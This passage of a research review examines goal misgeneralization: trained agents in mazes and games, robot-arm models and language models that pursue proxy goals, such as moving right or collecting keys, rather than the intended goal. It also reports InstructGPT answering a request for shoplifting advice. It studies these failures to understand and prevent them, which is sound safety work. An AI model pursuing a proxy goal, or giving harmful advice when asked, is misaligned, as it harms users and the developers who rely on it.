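A statistical model predicted the network's choices with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese by path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance improved the prediction even when the model included the path length. An efficient cheese-seeker would consider only the number of steps, so the network seems to have been drawn to cheese that was close in the image, even if the walls made the path there long.

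Mini and colleagues inspected one of the network's middle layers to see how the network represented the cheese. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze, and eleven of them tracked the cheese. When they replaced the values in those eleven channels with values from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the network's preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The network had therefore learned both cues, and which one the agent followed depended on the situation. The network in LaBonte and Muthukumar's preliminary experiments also learned both cues, with separate groups of neurons for the intended cue and the proxy.

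In another maze experiment, the color and shape of the goal object came apart, and the agent followed the color.

### Keys and chests

A proxy does not have to match the reward exactly in training. In Keys and Chests, a game that Matthew Barnett proposed, an agent collects keys in a maze and earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Koch's group trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

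Keys were scarce in training, and nearly every key led to a reward, so an agent could do very well by gathering every key and opening chests along the way. In the test mazes, half of the keys were useless, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the edge of the screen.

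The cues here are the number of keys and the number of chests the agent can still open. Langosco's group suggest that the agent learned the proxy because it picks up keys more often than it opens chests. The training algorithm compares outcomes with an estimate of future reward. When keys are scarce, picking one up raises this estimate by almost the value of a chest, so the algorithm could reinforce the pickup long before the agent opens a chest. The researchers didn't vary how often keys led to reward in training, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

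The failure is also milder than in CoinRun, because the agent still opened chests. A detour for a useless key does little harm, since each step of delay reduces the value of later reward by 0.1% and a 50-step trip reduces it by about 5%. The goals "collect all the keys, then open the chests" and "collect as many keys as possible" describe much of this behavior equally well, and the first is much closer to the intended goal. The agent's attempts to reach the keys in the inventory display are better evidence that keys had become attractive in themselves.

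### An actor and a critic with different proxies

The *critic* is the part of the network that estimates future reward, and the *actor* is the part that chooses actions. In these agents, the two shared most of their layers. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, but the actor does not use them when it plays, so the two parts can respond differently to a new situation.

Langosco's group tested the CoinRun critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The critic had learned to use the wall as a proxy for the coin.

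The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that acted on the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. The actor's behavior fits the goal of moving right, while the critic's output fits the goal of being at the wall. In ordinary levels, both goals lead the agent to the wall, because nothing lies beyond it.

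The mismatch between the actor and the critic matters for remedies, because a critic that correctly valued the coin would not guarantee an actor that pursued it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two parts have different inductive biases. Both parts may have relied on cues that were easier to learn than the coin, since the wall is large and always near the reward, and moving right doesn't require recognizing the wall. But the experiment did not test this explanation by varying the size of the wall or the visibility of the coin. The space beyond the wall was also new to both parts of the network, so the 114 cases are stronger evidence of the mismatch than of what the actor was pursuing.

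Training a network to predict reward may encourage it to use proxies. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that estimating future reward accurately requires details that are irrelevant to choosing good actions, and that these details can influence the actor when it shares layers with the critic, which makes the estimates. In the paper's experiments, agents trained on more levels had less accurate critics but played better on new levels. This fits the argument, but training on more levels could have caused both changes independently.

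### A formal test for having a goal

To tell a wrong goal from a capability failure, Langosco's group use a method that Laurent Orseau and others proposed in 2018. It compares two explanations of a path τ. An *agent* moves toward some goal R. A *device* follows a fixed table d that assigns an action to each observation. Both take a random action with probability ε:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

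p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η(d) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | d) dε

Here η is the *prior*, the weight given to each goal or table before seeing the path. One formula averages over all goals and the other over all tables, and both average over all values of ε. The path counts as goal-directed if the average over goals is larger.

The researchers calculated both quantities on a 20 × 20 grid. Every accessible square was a possible goal, and a device observed only what kind of square it was facing. In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path.

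| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after its starting point has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly separates the wandering path from the rest. But the researchers generated all of these paths with simple rules that imitated each kind of behavior, such as "take the shortest path to the old position," rather than taking them from a trained network. The figures therefore show that the definition works on clear cases, not that the CoinRun or maze agents satisfy it.

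Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Dividing systems into agents and devices is also restrictive. They give groups of agents as an example that does not fit. The maze network, which pursued the cheese or the corner depending on the layout, is also hard to classify.

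The definition can exclude even the simplest wrong goal. In an open 20 × 20 grid, if an agent chooses at random between equally short routes, a straight walk to the right-hand wall strongly supports only one of the 400 possible goals, the square where the walk ends. About a quarter of all devices go right whenever they face an empty square, and each of them would produce this walk, so the test would favor a device over an agent by roughly 100 to 1. Obstacles make a path harder for a simple device to reproduce, so there is a stronger case that an agent that avoids CoinRun's enemies has a goal, but nobody has done the calculation for that game.

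Shah's group use definitions that don't require the calculation. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, and the model is capable of a task if brief further training or a suitable prompt would make it perform well. They call this definition of capability provisional. Their approach is easier to apply to large systems than the calculation, but it requires more judgment because many goals can be consistent with the same behavior.

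### When the agent's own success changes the situation

In the CoinRun and maze tests, the experimenter changed the environment. Two of Shah's cases show that an agent can also cause such a change.

In Monster Gridworld, an agent on a 14 × 14 grid earns a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. A shield earns nothing, but it destroys the next monster that attacks. The agent should collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterward. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200-step episodes.

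During the first 25 steps, monsters are almost always present, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" usually lead to the same actions. After that, trained agents often destroy all the monsters. Agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields even when the monsters were gone, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps, which had experienced a world without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

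The agents partly failed to use one cue, the presence of monsters. Even the short episodes gave some information about the intended goal, since apples earned points and shields never did. The agents also gave up only some of the apples, which again looks like partial reliance on a proxy. Shah's group varied the episode length and found that missing situations cause the failure. They did not test why the agents favored shields when those situations were missing. A natural explanation is that the agents relied on an easier cue, since a rule that ignores the monsters is simpler than one that depends on them.

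Tree Gridworld removes the boundary between training and use. An agent on a 10 × 10 grid earns a point for every tree it chops, and it keeps learning without the environment ever resetting. With n trees standing, the probability that a new one appears in a given step is

r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

This is about 0.29 with nine trees, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. If walking time is ignored, an agent that keeps nine trees standing can therefore harvest about three times as many trees in the long run as one that keeps a single tree.

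At first the agent moved at random and chopped few trees, so every improvement in chopping raised its reward, and the goal of chopping as fast as possible did not yet conflict with the goal of chopping sustainably. Once the agent became skilled, it felled nearly all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the environment it was learning from, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. By the end, it had learned to chop readily when there were at least seven trees and to mostly leave them alone when there were fewer.

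Continual learning corrected the agent's goal only after the agent had depleted the trees, and only because they could grow back. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered. Each new action a continual learner takes is a test of what it has learned so far, and its own progress can lead to situations its past experience does not cover.

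The competing cues are a tree within reach and the number of trees left. Denser reward could explain why the agent relied on the first, because chopping is rewarded immediately while restraint is rewarded later, through regrowth. The researchers changed the regrowth rate but not the delay, so they did not test this explanation. The failure does not seem to be one of capability, because the agent felled trees efficiently and sparing them required no skill it lacked. The case is still less clear than CoinRun, because the agent learned the intended behavior with continued training.

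### Following an unreliable guide

The remaining example from Shah's group that doesn't involve a language model is an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. It moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and earns reward for visiting five colored spheres in the right order, which changes between episodes. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

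Shah's group replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent still followed it, navigating competently while losing points, and scored far worse than a random policy. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to detect the mistake. When Shah's group instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a capability failure.

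The agent followed the partner's path, which was a proxy, when it should have relied on the reward it observed. Following the partner had always been right in training, so the agent never had to check the reward. The path was probably also the easier cue, because the training included a separate loss for predicting the partner's position, which pushed the network to represent it. Retraining the agent without that loss could test this explanation, but Shah and colleagues did not do so.

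### Were these environments built to fail?

It is partly right to object that the experimenters made the intended goal impossible to identify and then blamed the agent for guessing wrong. Koch's group acknowledge that one might think it unreasonable to expect the agent to single out the coin, but they argue that realistic environments are also likely to contain proxies that track the reward in training and stop tracking it later.

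CoinRun's history supports that answer. OpenAI created the game to measure how well agents generalize to new levels (*Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*), and the coin was at the end of the level by default. Koch's group changed the test levels, but the link between the coin and the end of the level already existed. The researchers did alter the cheese maze and Keys and Chests to introduce a proxy.

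Proxies are also common in ordinary environments such as standard Atari games, but they do not always produce a wrong goal. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its position reveals the ball's height. An agent in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) easily beat this opponent but could not return the ball when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of agent on variations of 17 Atari games. Most of the variations were simplifications, such as stopping the cars on a road that the player has to cross. Every kind of agent performed worse overall, while people coped well with such changes. These are mostly capability failures. The Pong agent, for example, played badly without the opponent's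 paddle because it had used the paddle as a proxy for the ball's position, not for the goal of the game.

The closest parallel to the coin comes from robotics. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The models had learned from demonstrations in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. When the researchers swapped the requested object with another one, five models still moved the arm competently, but reached almost exclusively for the place where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, found the object in 42 of 200 episodes.

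The cues are the object's current position in the image and the position associated with the familiar scene or instruction. Zhang's group went further than the game studies in tracing how each cue reached the action. In π0.5, the instruction can affect the arm through the image, by helping to locate the named object, or directly. They blocked each path in turn, using a stricter count under which the unmodified model reached the moved object 29 times in 200:

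- With the path through the image blocked, it never reached the object.
- With the direct path blocked, it reached the object 64 times.
- In the original scenes, where both cues agree, it reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct path blocked.

The model could therefore locate the object to some extent, but it usually relied on the remembered position. It meets Shah's requirement that a system be capable of the intended task better than π0, another of the six models, which did not reach the moved object under either block. The experiment shows which path carried the proxy, but not why training made the model rely on it so strongly.

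Other tests of robot models had similar results. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that reached for a bottle of salad dressing in its usual place after the researchers had removed the bottle, and that made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), four models mostly still went for the original object when the instruction named a different one in the same scene. Although the researchers designed these tests to expose reliance on proxies, nobody had designed the training data to cause it.

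These cases show that the failure is not limited to contrived games. They don't show how often it occurs, because researchers choose striking failures to report and choose the changes that reveal them. Shah and colleagues therefore called for more systematic work, such as estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to a wrong goal when they change. Brown and Young have started on this by training agents with more than 100 different procedures and testing each in over 250 new environments.

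## Experiments on which goal an agent acquires: seed, salience and order of training

Most of the experiments on agents showed that an agent followed a proxy instead of the intended goal, but not why. Researchers have looked more closely at one kind of conflict, in which an agent learns to reach an object that always has the same color and shape, and then has to choose between an object with the right color and one with the right shape. Its choice might depend on the seed, on the *salience* of each feature, or on the order of tasks if it trains on several in turn. Salience is how strongly a feature of the goal influences what the agent later pursues, much like availability in a classifier.

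### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so only color and shape identified the goal. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward fits "reach lines" and "reach yellow things" equally well.

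The figure may overstate the preference for color. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent often could not see the line. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks the image to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line in about half of the levels and the gem in about a fifth. If the line was invisible in half of the 102 trials and the agent always took the gem in those, it took the gem in only 78% of the others.

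### A thousand agents that differ in their seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler game with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends, and newly drawn objects in pure colors that remain visible after shrinking. This cut a training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. They differed only in their random seed, which set both their initial weights and their training mazes. Each agent then faced the same 1,000 new mazes, which contained two objects. Agents sometimes step on one object on the way to the other, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

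Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. Both groups navigated well, and the seed alone determined whether an agent appeared to pursue a color or a shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the agents receive color. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in the red and green grids and low values in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either red or green. An agent that uses the red grid can't detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green grid detects both objects, and in that grid the green line looks just like the goal from training.

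Brightness in the green channel can't fully explain the agent's preference for the line, however, because a yellow gem is as bright in that channel as a green line. Shape seems to determine which one the agent chooses once both are visible.

The textured backgrounds of the mazes favor some color channels over others, which may be why fewer agents preferred the red line than the green one. With black backgrounds, about as many of 100 new agents preferred the red line as the green one when they had to choose between them, and many had no strong preference. This resembles the random selection of views in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory.

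An agent's choice between the green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). If the channel explained everything, the first choice would fully predict the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned both a color and a shape.

Another result fits the explanation less well. A red line on a black background is visible only in the red channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on it to generalize in the same way. But when 100 such agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, even though the yellow line is identical to the training goal in the red channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't explain this, but they noticed that these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps mistaking them for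 walls. Some agents might have avoided the yellow line for the same reason, because it contains green.

Some behaviors were very rare. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If one seed in 512 produces such an agent, a researcher would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

### Twelve goals and 276 choices

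Brown and Young varied the goal instead of the seed. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes to a black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained a separate copy of each agent further on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in the main analysis. Another 190 agents trained with a worthless second object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

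The tests placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. The objects came in four colors and six shapes, including a color and two shapes that had never been goals, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent spent 100 episodes on each pair.

An agent that had only ever pursued one kind of object might choose erratically between two unfamiliar ones. To check, the researchers gave every object a score s for each agent, as chess ratings do for players, and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

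P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near ties. The agents' preferences therefore formed a fairly consistent ranking, although training had not rewarded consistency.

Shape usually influenced the ranking more than color, but the strength of individual features varied widely. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the most influence and black had the least. The maze walls were black, so that color did little to distinguish a goal from its surroundings.

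### What an earlier goal leaves behind

Training on a new goal did not erase the old one. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Agents trained with more distinct features also pursued more kinds of objects.

When the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent that already pursued red objects and then trained on red crosses came to value crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. In the training curves, agents often performed badly for a while after the goal changed, but some did not, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. This suggests that such agents learn less about the new feature because they earn reward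 from the beginning and have little left to learn from, as in gradient starvation.

Reversing the order in which an agent was trained on two goals could change its final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but the researchers saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online post from 2022, suggests that agents tend to acquire the simplest goal that succeeds in training, because a simple goal constrains fewer of the network's weights, so more weight settings produce it. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more. In these experiments, the agents valued crosses differently depending on whether crosses appeared in the first or second stage of training. The goal "reach crosses" is equally simple in both cases, so simplicity can't be the only factor.

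Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Comparing two of their agents gives weak evidence, because the experiments with hundreds of seeds suggest that another seed could have reversed the result. The average effects are more reliable because they combine many sequences with different colors and shapes.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, the latent variables w, and simulates how training changes those ten numbers.

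The method describes an object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each color and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere. Its value to the simulated agent is

v = φ · S w

S is a *saliency matrix* that is the same for all agents. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others. In a maze with objects a and b, the simulated agent reaches a first with probability

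p_a = e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b))

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object.

To simulate training on a single goal, the method takes 100 steps of gradient ascent on

J = p + τ h(p)

where p is the probability of reaching the goal. The entropy h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The gradient is

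∇J = (1 − τv) p (1 − p) Sᵀφ

Every step moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, until the goal's value reaches 1/τ. A second stage of training starts from the w the first stage produced.

An outer loop adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w until the simulated choices match those of the real agents as closely as possible. These are 57 numbers in total, and all 298 agents share them.

Because w moves in a fixed direction, one formula gives the effect of a whole training stage. If the goal g has value v beforehand, the value of any feature i changes by

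(1/τ − v) × M_ig / M_gg

Here M = SSᵀ measures the similarity between features. M_ig adds up the similarities between feature i and the goal's two features, and M_gg does the same for the goal with itself.

The fitted τ is 0.698, so training raises the goal's value to 1/τ = 1.433. In the fitted M, red has a similarity of 4.516 with itself, cross has 8.882 with itself, and the two have −0.414 with each other. For a red cross, M_gg is therefore 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.570. If all values start at zero, training on red crosses gives

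- red: 1.433 × (4.516 − 0.414) / 12.570 = 0.47
- cross: 1.433 × (8.882 − 0.414) / 12.570 = 0.97

Now suppose the agent first trains on red diamonds. Red then has a value of 0.80 and cross a value of −0.20, so a red cross already has a value of 0.60. That leaves only 0.83 to gain in the second stage, and the two features share it in the same proportions as before. The same calculation gives the final values for other histories.

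| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The third row shows all three effects of earlier training. The diamond keeps most of its value, red becomes stronger, and the cross gains much less than it would have alone. Reversing the order more than doubles the final value of the cross.

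The fitted model starts from slightly negative values, which changes these figures but not the pattern. With those starting values, it predicts that an agent trained only on red crosses would choose a blue cross over a red ring 87% of the time when it reaches one of them. Training on red diamonds first would lower the figure to 35%, so an earlier task can switch the predicted preference from shape to color.

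Brown and Young compared the method with simpler alternatives. The table shows the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, a measure of error that is zero for a perfect prediction. In the middle column, the models predicted choices for a random quarter of the training histories after being fitted to the rest. In the right-hand column, they predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages after being fitted only to agents trained in one.

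| Prediction method | Held-out histories | Two stages from one |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of goals | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds separate values for pairs of features | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| Ignores similarity between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

On the data used for fitting, the full method also picked the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs that were not near ties. This falls to 79.03% counting only the episodes in which the agent reached an object.

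Ignoring earlier goals raised the error on held-out histories by about a third. The order of the goals has a real but much smaller effect, and it explains only a small part of the differences between agents. A model that treated all the goals as simultaneous predicted held-out histories almost as well as one that used their order, though it fell further behind when it had to predict two-stage agents from single-stage ones.

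Some error comes from assuming that an object's value is the sum of its color and shape values. Even when the researchers fitted these values directly to each agent's choices, the error was 0.125. It fell to 0.092 when each object could have its own value. The experiments also cover only one kind of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages of training.

### Why color won in one maze and shape in another

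The yellow-line agents mostly followed color, while Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape. Although both sets of agents used convolutional networks, Brown and Young attribute their result to this architecture. They cite *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which reported a preference for shape in convolutional image classifiers.

An earlier experiment suggests that the training data can determine which cue an agent relies on. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained agents in a simulated room to approach whichever of two objects matched a word. A nonsense word such as "dax" always went with a black pencil. In the test, the agent received the word and had to choose between, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork.

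Agents that had learned eight color words and eight shape words followed color. They followed shape only after learning 20 shape words and no color words. Hill and colleagues point out that color is present directly in the pixels, whereas a network has to compute shape. They argue that the earlier classifiers preferred shape because ImageNet, the photo dataset used to train them, has many more categories based on shape than on color.

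That argument doesn't explain why Brown and Young's agents preferred shape, because those agents started from random weights and the goal's color and shape were equally reliable in their first stage of training. A likelier explanation is that the particular colors and shapes differed in salience. In the fitted similarity matrix, a feature's similarity with itself measures its strength. By this measure, shapes are stronger than colors on average, but not in every pair. The cross scores 8.9 and the plus and ring 6.1 each, while blue (4.8) and red (4.5) both score above the diamond (3.5).

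The size of the objects in pixels may add to the difference. Brown and Young gave each object 16 × 16 pixels. In the original yellow-line mazes, a visible object often covered only one to four pixels, which leaves little shape to learn. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek enlarged the objects, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, so size is not the full explanation. Many switched to the line when it was green, so the result also depends on the colors tested.

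Chance best explains the even split between the red and green lines, where neither cue had a clear advantage and only the seed differed. Salience better explains the strong influence of crosses and the weak influence of black, which appear in averages over many goals. The preference for the gem over the red line seems to involve both chance and salience, since most seeds, but not all, produced it.

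Comparing only color and shape may also be too narrow. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) notes that early reports that networks prefer shape may have resulted from comparing shape only with color. A network that prefers shape to color may still prefer texture to shape.

### One goal or several

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals rather than a single goal, and that it was often hard to explain why they chose one over another. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, as a hidden instruction would.

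The best-studied case is the maze network that pursued both the cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that it had several goals that depended on the context. The agent made a four-square detour to get the cheese in one maze but passed up a two-square detour in another, where the cheese was farther from the corner.

In training, the cheese was usually near the corner but not in it, so going to the corner would often have missed the cheese. The two goals therefore did not fit the training mazes equally well. The network may have learned one rule that brought it near the cheese and another that took over at close range. Outside the training mazes, the two rules could lead to different places.

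Experiments that changed the network's internal activity give some support to this account. Mini and colleagues recorded one layer's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from that layer's activity as the agent moved. In 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the agent more likely to go there. Making both changes at once produced both effects, which suggests that the two tendencies are at least partly separate.

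A commenter on the original write-up by Mini and colleagues objected that the altered activity might represent where the cheese is, not a motivation to reach it. One of the researchers' own results supports this objection. Subtracting the difference recorded in one maze also worked in another maze if the cheese was in the same place, but generally not if it was somewhere else, as one would expect if the subtraction kept the rest of the network from detecting the cheese. The researchers replied that several channels track the cheese and seem to make the agent more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions, so location and motivation may not be separable in this network.

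*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests that the fault may lie in specific channels that work unreliably in unfamiliar mazes. If those channels sometimes fail to detect the cheese, some of the trips to the corner are partly failures of perception and don't show that the network ranks the corner above the cheese.

The consistent rankings that Brown and Young found don't show that each of their agents had a single goal. Each preference is an average over 100 mazes, so an agent could choose differently depending on the layout and still have a stable ranking overall. Their model also gives separate values to red, crosses and diamonds. It predicts the same choices whether we call the sum of these values a single complicated goal or call each one a separate goal.

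## Evidence from language models and reward models

In mazes and video games, the competing cues are objects, colors and positions. For a language model, a cue can be the usual course of a conversation, a label at the top of a prompt or the tone of an answer. Researchers have found similar failures with these cues, though only a few experiments isolate the cause.

### Needless questions and advice on theft

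Shah and colleagues included two language models among their examples of goal misgeneralization. The clearer case is Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the value of each unknown in an expression such as x + y − 3, then evaluates the expression. Every sample expression had exactly two unknowns. The researchers tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns.

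Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly but asked needless questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had replied, although the prompt had told it to give the value once all the variables were known. The ten samples fit both "ask about every unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering," and Gopher's behavior matched the second rule.

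Gopher's weights didn't change during this experiment, because it learned the task from the prompt alone. The theories about gradient descent therefore don't directly explain which rule it followed. The experiment shows that a few examples in a prompt can underspecify a task in the same way a training set can.

The other case is InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store, which may reflect a learned goal of being informative. GPT-3, an earlier model without this fine-tuning, continued the same question with a list of similar questions, which suggests that InstructGPT's tendency to answer came from fine-tuning. One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah's group that the feedback on such answers was probably noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others rejecting it. If so, the reward was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and Shah's group considers it unclear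 whether the case counts as goal misgeneralization.

### Selecting between two installed policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* by building the competing policies, or ways of responding to prompts, into the model. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, and multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B".

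One policy, Alice, answers questions with label A correctly and refuses those with label B. The other, Bob, does the reverse. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,500 transcripts, half from each policy, in which every response began with the policy's name. Afterward, the model responded as Alice or as Bob with a probability of about one half each, whichever label it saw.

They then applied reinforcement learning using only questions with label A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma's 0.65. On the same questions with label B, its accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on label B instead led the model to respond as Bob, and its accuracy on label A fell sharply.

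The model could still answer the questions, since they differed only in their labels. The result also held without artificial labels. When the researchers instead used two different question sets, one on reading comprehension and one on science, training on either set reduced accuracy on the other to zero.

But the researchers had installed the mixture on purpose, and it lacked the policy a developer would want, which answers questions under both labels and would have earned as much reward as Alice. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select a policy that behaves badly elsewhere when the model has no good alternative available. It doesn't show which policy reinforcement learning selects when a good and a bad one earn the same reward.

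### Why the likelier policy gains faster

Barzdukas and colleagues address that question with a simplified mathematical model. The policies themselves stay fixed, and training changes only the probability w_i of using each one. Every policy has an adjustable score η_i, and

w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j)

If policy i earns an average reward r_i, the mixture earns R = Σ w_i r_i. Gradient ascent on R changes the scores at the rate

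dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R)

Proposition 2.1 has two parts, and both assume that the policies don't all earn the same reward. The first is that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its probability. The second concerns policies that share the highest reward r*. If i starts out likelier than j, the ratio of their probabilities keeps growing. One can see this by subtracting the rates for the two scores:

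d/dt log(w_i / w_j) = (w_i − w_j)(r* − R)

The right-hand side is positive as long as i is more likely and some worse policy still has nonzero probability. Suppose that two policies earn a reward of 1 and start with probabilities of 40% and 20%, while a third earns nothing and starts at 40%. By the time the third has fallen to 1%, the others are at about 88% and 11%, so the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 8:1 even though they earn the same reward.

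Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader ends up with all the probability, but their equations imply that it does. The scores' rates of change add up to zero, so the sum of the scores is constant. The scores of the worse policies fall without limit, so the score of at least one of the best policies must rise without limit. For two equally rewarded policies, the difference between e^(−η_i) and e^(−η_j) is also constant, which caps the score of the one that started behind. Only the initial leader's score can therefore rise without limit, unless several policies were tied for the lead. But the process slows as the worse policies' probabilities approach zero, so real training would usually stop long before the leader had all the probability.

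This resembles the selection of views by initial alignment in the multi-view theory. There, a view's initial advantage comes from random weights and varies with the seed, whereas a fine-tuned language model's initial preference for a cue comes from earlier training, so it is the same in every run that starts from the same model.

Both results also depend on how training updates the model. Under *natural gradient ascent*, which adjusts each step for how strongly the scores affect the probabilities, the two equally rewarded policies in the example would keep their ratio of 2 to 1 and end at 67% and 33%. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the ratio grows in this model only while a lower-reward policy is losing probability. If all policies earn the same reward, the mixture doesn't change.

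The Alice and Bob experiment tests only the first part of the proposition, because Bob earned nothing on label A. Nobody seems to have tested the second part in a language model.

### When the right answer is always A

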